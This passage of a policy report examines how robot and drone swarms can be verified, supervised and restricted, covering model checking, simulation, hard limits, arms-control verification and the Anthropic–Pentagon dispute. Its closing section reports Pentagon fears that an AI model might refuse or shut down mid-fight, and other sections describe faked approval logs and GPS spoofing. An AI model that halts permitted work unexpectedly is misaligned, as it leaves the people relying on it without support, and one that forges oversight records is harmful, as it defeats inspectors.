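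They tried this on a published algorithm that is supposed to gather robots into a cluster. The robots move on a grid of 25 cells and detect others up to one cell away. The threshold came out at 16 robots. In a swarm of that size, the checker would find that the robots do not reliably settle into a single lasting cluster, so the same is true of any larger swarm. No number of simulations could have established this. But the proof assumes that the robots are identical and all move in step, neither of which is true of real drones.

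Neural networks make checking much harder. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a network. In its test, a colony loses health whenever no agent stands guard, and an agent loses some health when it does. The paper proves that two agents can survive five rounds only if the colony starts with at least three.

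The network in this game had eight neurons in its hidden layers and one input, the agent's health. Even so, a direct check of a colony of six agents had not finished four rounds after an hour. By comparison, a target recogniser has tens of millions of weights and takes in whole images.

### Simulating it many times

Simulation can handle many more machines and more realistic physics, but it covers only the runs that someone tries. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares simulation with other methods on five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. The robots wander at random until they find something to carry. They must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the buffer around it.

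The team ran 1,000 simple simulations, 10 detailed ones and 5 trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also fed the simulation data into a model checker. Every method showed that robots would block the fire exit, although their program contained no instruction to go there.

The problem looked less serious in the detailed simulation than in the real trials. A robot was in the forbidden zone for an average of 46 seconds in simulation and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the buffer for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. With so few trials, some of the gap may be chance. Still, an army that had accepted a swarm because its drones strayed towards a village for only 11 seconds in simulation would have reason to worry that the real figure could be four times as high.

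*AERoS* (2023), a procedure for assuring swarm behaviour, recommends physical or simulated tests for a robot with a faulty wheel, because the physics is too complicated to model formally. It recommends formal analysis for questions such as how long robots stay in one state.

### Equations for the average

For very large groups, engineers can stop tracking individual machines and calculate what share of them is in each state. Suppose that every second 10% of a swarm's searching drones find something to track, and 5% of its tracking drones go back to searching:

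change in tracking drones per second = 0.10 × searching − 0.05 × tracking

The numbers stop changing when twice as many drones are tracking as searching. If the drones switch independently, a swarm of 300 will have 200 tracking on average, and between 184 and 216 about 95% of the time. The same equation is much less useful for a swarm of six, which will have four tracking on average but has a 10% chance of having two or fewer.

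*Efficient quantitative assessment of robot swarms* (2022) points out that solving such equations takes no more effort for a larger swarm, whereas simulations take longer with every robot added. Its own equations hold only while the robots are thinly spread. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) modelled swarms choosing between two options and compared the equations with simulations and real robots. The basic equations got only the general pattern right. Versions adapted to the particular robots matched the simulations closely. The real robots followed the same trends, deviating slightly, probably because some got stuck near the edge of the arena.

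A swarm can satisfy a rule about averages even if a few of its drones cause serious harm. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) defines a swarm as holding together if two members picked at random are unlikely to be more than a set distance apart. If the permitted chance of exceeding that distance is 1%, a swarm of 1,000 drones can meet the definition with five of them anywhere, including over a town.

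### Starting from the rule the group must obey

Engineers can start with what the group must do and derive the local rules for each robot from it, instead of writing the rules first and then finding out what the group does. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) does this for simple robots that cannot communicate and know only where their near neighbours are. The robots must arrange themselves into a chosen pattern without colliding or splitting into separate groups.

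The proof only has to consider what one robot can sense. If a robot can tell only whether each of the eight cells around it is occupied, it can find itself in 2⁸ = 256 situations, however large the swarm is. Engineers can check all 256 and forbid any move that might cause a collision or split the group. They can also prove that the swarm will eventually form the intended pattern. However, the proof doesn't set a time limit, and it doesn't cover cases where a robot misjudges where its neighbours are.

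This could work for spacing, formations and search patterns. It helps little with the most important rule, "never attack a civilian vehicle", because nobody can write that rule in terms of which neighbouring cells are occupied. Obeying it depends on the recogniser, and a proof about the swarm's movements does not cover the recogniser's mistakes.

### Hard limits on every machine

The most practical method is to restrict each member's actions rather than try to predict the swarm's behavior. Phillips and colleagues tried this outdoors with eight small quadcopters. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast that box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered.

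To test the system, the team ordered all of the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead. This is impressive because about 40% of the messages never arrived. The design copes by sending several warnings before a collision can happen. If each message has a 60% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does is

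1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

This calculation assumes that messages fail independently. If enemy jamming raised message loss to 90%, the figure would drop to 41%, and a drone that receives no messages continues as if its path were clear. Engineers could make drones brake whenever they lose contact, but an enemy could then stop the whole swarm by jamming it. Braking also wouldn't work for a weapon that can't hover.

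The drones' small computers were fast enough for almost 4,000 machines, but their shared radio network would fail long before that, so Phillips and colleagues identify communication as the limit on swarm size. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) proves a related safety condition for every move a pursuing aircraft can make in its model. The proof does not cover a pursuer faster than the model allows.

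A geographical lock on firing is simpler. Each drone needs only its own position to obey it, so it works for any number of drones. But the lock depends on that position being correct. If the enemy fakes the satellite signal for all the drones, the area where they can fire shifts for all of them at once.

A crew can divide some group limits among individual drones in advance. If a swarm of 50 drones may strike a bridge no more than five times, the crew can give only five single-warhead drones permission to attack it. The drones then don't need to communicate in flight to stay within the limit, but the swarm loses much of its flexibility, because the other 45 can't take over if the enemy shoots those five down.

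| Method | What it can establish | Number of machines | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | A rule holds in every run of the model | About five with realistic software; any number for simple identical agents | The model matches the machines |
| Simulation | Roughly how often a rule fails | Thousands in some cases | The simulator and its scenarios match the battlefield |
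| Equations for averages | The typical share of machines in each state or place | Large groups | Individual exceptions do not matter |
| Rules derived from a group requirement | The group never collides or splits | Any number | Every machine senses its neighbours correctly |
| Hard limits | No machine crosses its own limit | Eight in the outdoor collision tests; any number for a geographical fence | Positions are right and, for collisions, messages arrive |

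So a weapons reviewer could reasonably accept a proof that a swarm will stay inside a valley, but no method in the table would justify accepting a similar proof that the swarm will attack only tanks.

### Who gives the orders

Verbruggen distinguishes four ways to organise a swarm. A central controller can direct every machine, or orders can pass down through layers of leaders. Without a leader, the machines can agree on a plan by voting or bidding for tasks, or each can react to its neighbours. Many roboticists would not count the first two as swarms.

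| Organisation | What an operator can foresee | How an operator can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | The whole plan, if the controller displays it | One order to the controller | Fails if the enemy destroys or cuts off the controller |
| Leaders | The leaders' tasks, but less of what followers do | Orders to the leaders, who pass them on | Orders take time; followers may lose their leader |
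| Consensus | The available options, but often not which will win | An order that reaches every machine, or a new vote | People find it hard to see how close the group is to a decision |
| Local rules | The general pattern | An order that reaches every machine | Small changes can alter what the group does |

Armies like the last two because they survive jamming and have no single point of failure, but an operator has the least influence in those same conditions. A compromise is to let machines bid among themselves for search areas but require a central decision before any of them attacks. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020) treats the order a person gives, how it is distributed and how the machines coordinate as separate choices, so designers can mix them.

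According to Verbruggen, an operator has four ways to steer a leaderless swarm in flight. The operator can switch to another preset behaviour, change a setting such as the distance between machines, take control of one machine and let the others respond to it, or add virtual signals that attract or repel the machines. Preset behaviours, or "playbooks", are likely to be the most common on a battlefield. They are easier to test beforehand, but they include only what the designers thought a commander might want.

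A swarm also needs time to settle after an order, and a second order before then can make things worse. If a swarm has partly broken up, repeatedly telling it to regroup may scatter it further. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". An officer who sees drones drifting towards a village will find it hard to wait, and should not have to if the drones can stop firing without changing formation.

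Stopping everything is harder than it sounds. Take the message loss from the quadcopter tests and suppose that a commander sends the order to stop five times. Any one drone has only about a 1% chance of missing all five. But in a swarm of 100, the chance that at least one drone misses them is

1 − (1 − 0.4⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 64%

Ten repetitions would reduce this to about 1%, if losses were independent. A safer design makes each drone hold fire unless it keeps receiving permission. But an enemy could then disarm the swarm by jamming it, which armies hope autonomy will prevent.

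### What experts would ask a swarm

An operator who wants to know why a single drone turned left can look at that drone's inputs. With a swarm, the answer may lie in messages among dozens of machines. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm specialists what they would want to know. The specialists read about drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario the swarm suddenly stopped on the way, and in another it missed a casualty. The researchers sorted the explanations that the specialists offered and the questions that they would ask:

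| Subject | Explanations | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualty? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Are the robots' data in step? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can the sensors not detect? |
| Allocation of tasks | 14 | 8 | What if another group did this task? |
| Design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

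A display that shows "19 of 20 drones agree" could be dangerous, because the drones may have copied one label or made the same mistake. A better display would show how many drones identified the object from their own cameras, along with the images.

The specialists also described three obstacles. Reading an explanation takes time that an operator may not have. The amount of irrelevant detail grows quickly with the number of robots. The explanation may also be wrong because messages are missing or out of date, and some specialists would rather not show it in that case. A single drone's heat map can misrepresent the drone's neural network, but it isn't out of date in this way.

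Summaries may help with the second obstacle. Naiseh and colleagues cite an experiment that compared no explanations, explanations from every machine and a filtered selection. People preferred the selection, which also led to more trust and better understanding, though the experiments on single systems showed that more trust is a doubtful benefit. Naiseh and colleagues' own survey collected opinions about an imaginary rescue, mostly from academics, so its findings are ideas worth testing on soldiers.

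### How many machines one person can supervise

The number of drones one person can supervise depends on what that person has to decide. Suppose each drone reports a possible target every ten minutes and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to examine it. Twenty drones would take up all of the supervisor's time. With 100 drones, the supervisor would have six seconds per target, less than the Patriot crew had in 2003.

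People can direct many more machines if they only set the group's tasks. OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities, ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Raytheon, one of the contractors, says that a single operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Researchers from Oregon State University estimated the operators' workload from body sensors and found that it often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time. The operators were choosing tactics for groups of machines in a mock town and did not have to judge whether individual attacks would be lawful.

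### Swarms in the field

Drones flying together are a swarm only if they coordinate. Drone light shows follow a script, and the Lowy Institute classes the early mass drone attacks on a Russian airbase in Syria and on Saudi oil facilities as "proto-swarm" attacks at best, because the drones did not cooperate in flight. The same applies to Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, in which Ukraine said it used 117 drones, each with its own operator.

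In 2020 UNIDIR listed military swarm projects in the United States, China, Turkey and the European Union, including a swarm version of the Kargu, and found that none had reached operational use. Replicator, a programme Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of machines within two years but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. That target measured production, and machines delivered in large numbers may still fly separately rather than as a swarm.

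Trials of uncrewed boats for the US Navy had more basic problems. According to press reports, one boat stalled during a 2025 test off California and another ran into it. In an earlier accident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The reports attributed both accidents to software faults and human error. Neither required emergent behaviour, and a swarm would have its own ways of failing in addition to these.

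The clearest claim of swarming in combat comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company. It said in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used its software more than 100 times, typically with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. By its account, people choose the target area and authorise the attack, and the drones coordinate with each other to set the timing and order of the strikes. If that is accurate, this is a real swarm, though a very small one, and people make the most important decision, whether to attack.

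This description comes from the product's maker, and outsiders would struggle to check it. On video, three drones that divide up targets by software look much like three drones whose pilots are talking to each other. Logs of the messages between the drones would show which was happening and whether a person approved each attack.

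## Whether restrictions would be obeyed and what they would cost

Without a drone's logs, outsiders can hardly tell whether a person approved its attack. A government that gives up some autonomous weapons therefore has to worry that its rivals have kept theirs. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that every arms agreement raises the concern that a violator will gain an advantage in war. The size of that advantage depends on what the rule forbids.

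### What a violator would gain

A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict requires armies to give up fairly little, because an army that breaks it gets a weapon that may attack its own troops. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from the coalition they were protecting, killing three aircrew. Armies therefore have a reason to want predictable weapons whatever their enemies do, and common rules would also protect allies who fight beside them with different equipment.

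A violator would mostly gain time. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks, and a law-abiding army needs three weeks to retrain, test and legally review its target-recognition software. That software will always be out of date, while a rival that skips the tests can send out an update in two days. The law-abiding army could narrow the gap by automating its tests, or by using each update only in places without civilians until the tests are finished, but it would probably still be slower.

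A broader ban would put states that obey it at a greater disadvantage. If it covered every recogniser that nobody can fully explain, a violator could keep software that may be more accurate than anything a compliant opponent could use.

### Jamming over Ukraine

The most concrete military argument for autonomy is radio jamming. A jammer can drown out both the video a remotely piloted drone sends to its pilot and the commands it receives. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* adds that autonomous weapons may relieve shortages of soldiers and be cheap enough to lose.

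Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used software to take over some of the drone operator's tasks. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). In Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases that June, pilots chose the targets, but the drones could keep steering if they lost the signal.

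At 20 metres per second, a drone that loses contact with its pilot 500 metres from a vehicle the pilot has chosen must follow that vehicle for 25 seconds. If it loses contact 20 kilometres away, it flies alone for about 17 minutes and may have to find a target itself. Most governments and campaigners define autonomous weapons in a way that covers only the second case. Restrictions on autonomous weapons would therefore still let a defender use software that finishes an attack a person has already decided on, which is one of the most useful answers to jamming.

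There are other ways to deal with jamming. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, although the cable limits their range and can snag. A jammer also reveals its position by transmitting, so a weapon with a short hand-written rule can home in on it. Neither method helps much against moving vehicles far behind the front, where a strict ban would be a real military disadvantage. Conditions on use would be a smaller one. For example, they might allow a drone to hunt tracked armour in an area that civilians have left.

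Missile defence is a weaker argument against restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond and a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. These are good reasons not to ban all autonomy, but neither the ICRC nor the group Article 36 proposes such a ban.

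### Weapons that do not exist yet

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, also objects to rules with a list of exceptions, because he cannot predict every military use of AI over the next 20 years. A rule written for today's target-recognition software might keep a safer weapon out of service. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, raises the question of whether autonomous weapons might be to artillery shells what self-driving cars are to human drivers. An unguided shell can't recognise a bus. Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians overall, but a permanent ban could prevent armies from using one that did.

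An expiry date keeps a weapons restriction from becoming obsolete, but the restriction may then expire just as the weapon becomes useful. In 1899, a conference in The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier argued for limiting the ban to five years. He said that balloons could not be aimed, but that later aircraft might strike precisely enough to make war less destructive. The ban lapsed. States renewed it in 1907, but several great powers stayed out, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

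A general standard, such as a requirement that users can anticipate a weapon's effects, avoids the problem because it allows any future weapon that complies. But the standard is vague, and several governments gave that as their reason for opposing wording of this kind in Geneva.

### Armed groups and fast crises

GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that traditional arms control is obsolete for autonomous weapons because they are developed from civilian AI. An armed group can buy a quadcopter, download a program that recognises vehicles and add explosives, and a treaty between states won't prevent this. But a government that ships 2,000 drones with software trained on military footage, which rules on transfers would cover, is more dangerous than a workshop that builds 20. Such rules would not always work; according to the UN panel, the Kargu-2 drones in Libya arrived in breach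 of an arms embargo.

Requiring weapons to be predictable would restrain armed groups less than limiting arms transfers would, because a group that wants to terrorise a town may not care which building its drone hits.

Fast reactions between opposing systems could turn an accident into a war. If two automatic defences exchange fire every 20 seconds and a government needs 30 minutes to assemble its leaders, there will be 90 exchanges before the leaders can decide anything. Each side may also feel pressure to attack first if it expects the other's machines to react faster than its own commanders can.

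During the stock market crash of May 2010, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards. In a war, no comparable authority can pause both sides. Each side could cap the number of shots its weapons may fire before a person renews their permission, but a ship that reaches its cap while missiles are still coming is in serious danger, so a cap is easier to accept for offensive weapons than for defensive ones.

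The evidence on escalation is mostly reasoning and analogy, and some of it suggests that autonomous weapons could make escalation less likely. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That drone was remotely piloted, but the loss of an autonomous one could lead to the same restraint.

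### What an inspector cannot see

According to an article in Lawfare, a major impediment to restrictions is the difficulty of verifying how armies use autonomous systems. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. If only a software setting enforces that requirement, an army could change the setting soon after an inspector leaves.

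According to *AI Verification* (2021), Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, considered verification effective if it reveals any "militarily significant" violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. Satellites have time to find secret missile silos because they take months to build, but a country with 10,000 lawful, supervised drones could make them autonomous with one software update. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining inspections of factories and bases with national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically. That seems optimistic when the violation could be a software update that requires no new factory.

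Predictability is even harder to inspect than autonomy because it depends on where the army uses the weapon, on what the weapon's crew knows, and on model weights that no inspector can interpret.

A rule that only requires a person to approve each target is also easy to evade, because a government could technically comply by having an operator approve one every two seconds. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the distinction between autonomous weapons and software that advises people can blur in practice.

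Weak verification is common in arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Treaties on high-risk weapons generally have stronger verification, but the Biological Weapons Convention scores low on it, according to another analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The Soviet Union joined that convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, partly in laboratories that could pass as civilian.

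### Lasers, mines and a failure rate in a treaty

A 1995 CCW protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have adopted such lasers widely. Armies give up little by obeying it, because they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if such a laser accidentally blinds someone. Armies would probably also obey a ban on weapons that learn during an attack, and lose little by it, since few seem to want them.

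The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines required much more. Its members had to destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land within ten and report every year. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some countries bordering Russia decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends.

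Some member states abandoned a ban on an object that anyone can photograph because they feared a neighbour that had never accepted the ban. A ban on opaque target recognisers would face the same pressure, and violations would be harder to see.

The mine treaty also contains a close parallel to the problem of supervised drones. A Claymore is a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty permits a Claymore that a soldier sets off by hand but forbids one set off by a tripwire. The device is the same, so its legality depends on whether a person decides to fire it. An inspector can see a tripwire, but could less easily tell whether a person decides when a drone fires.

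The closest precedent for a rule on predictability is the CCW's mine protocol, as amended in 1996, which sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. All six of the countries named above as outside the mine ban have accepted this numerical standard for hidden electronics.

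A weapon that meets such a number in tests may not meet it in war. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's tests implied that about 1 in 10,000 would fail. US government auditors later reported that a clearance contractor in Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 that had not destroyed themselves, which would be about 1.7% of the total. The timer in these mines is also much simpler than a recogniser, because it does the same job in a desert and in a town. A failure rate for recognisers would mean little unless the treaty also specified the surroundings, the targets and the mix of traffic.

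### Checking records and limits

States could check some things without reading one another's software. Inspectors could bring a sealed set of pictures, watch an army run its recogniser on them and see only the scores. They could also record the digital fingerprint of the tested version and later compare it with the software in munitions picked at random from a depot. The army could keep the network's weights secret, but the tests would reveal the conditions in which its weapon fails. An enemy could exploit that information, so the army might accept such tests only from allies or a neutral body.

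Investigators could use logs to check afterwards whether people had controlled an attack. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that secure records can help prove this for armed uncrewed vehicles. An army could secure a log by computing its digital fingerprint after each strike and depositing only the fingerprint with an international body. If someone disputes the strike, the army hands over the log, and the body computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the deposited one to see whether the log has been changed.

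Inspectors could also open logs at random. If 5% of an army's attacks broke the rules, checking 60 logs would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, provided the logs were honest and complete. But software that fakes an operator's approval will write a convincing log, and the army may never deposit a fingerprint for an attack it wants to hide. A jammed munition can't transmit its log before it explodes, so the records would be poorest where armies have the most reason to use autonomy. The launching unit could at least record the software version, the search area and the time limit before take-off.

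Inspectors can partly check some limits on use from outside the weapon. A drone with a speed of 20 metres per second and a 20-minute battery cannot fly further than 24 kilometres, whatever its software does. Inspectors can also count its warheads.

### A supplier that refused

Companies can refuse to supply weapons software that no treaty forbids. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did so in a dispute with the US Department of War. Its terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February Anthropic refused.

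The company's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might later prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the systems' reliability. The statement gives no error rates.

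The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michael was more open about wanting autonomy, and said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle". Fortune (2026) quotes his fear that a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software during a fight, when soldiers depended on it. Anthropic was worried about how often Claude would make mistakes, and both concerns could be justified.

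The US District Court for the Northern District of California examined part of Michael's concern. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The department tests each new model before approving it. But Anthropic also cannot see how the department uses Claude or enforce its own limits on that use by technical means. If the department had signed the contract and then broken it, Anthropic might never have found out.

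OpenAI accepted the department's terms but kept its models in the cloud, where it can run its own checks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This seems too confident. A weapon with a working radio link could receive targets from a model in the cloud, although OpenAI would have some chance of noticing. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause forbids little by itself. OpenAI believes the contract preserves today's rules even if the government changes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that this is wrong under American contract law.

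Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority was still worried even though deployed models are frozen, because the department will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The dissenting judge warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

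Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request. The second designation apparently still stands. The case depends on the government's powers and motives, so it is unlikely to settle whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

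Fortune reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026, which gave Anthropic unusual leverage. Michael says that Google, OpenAI and xAI have since agreed to the department's terms. Drones can recognise targets without a large language model, so even a joint refusal by all four companies would not have stopped armies from building autonomous weapons.
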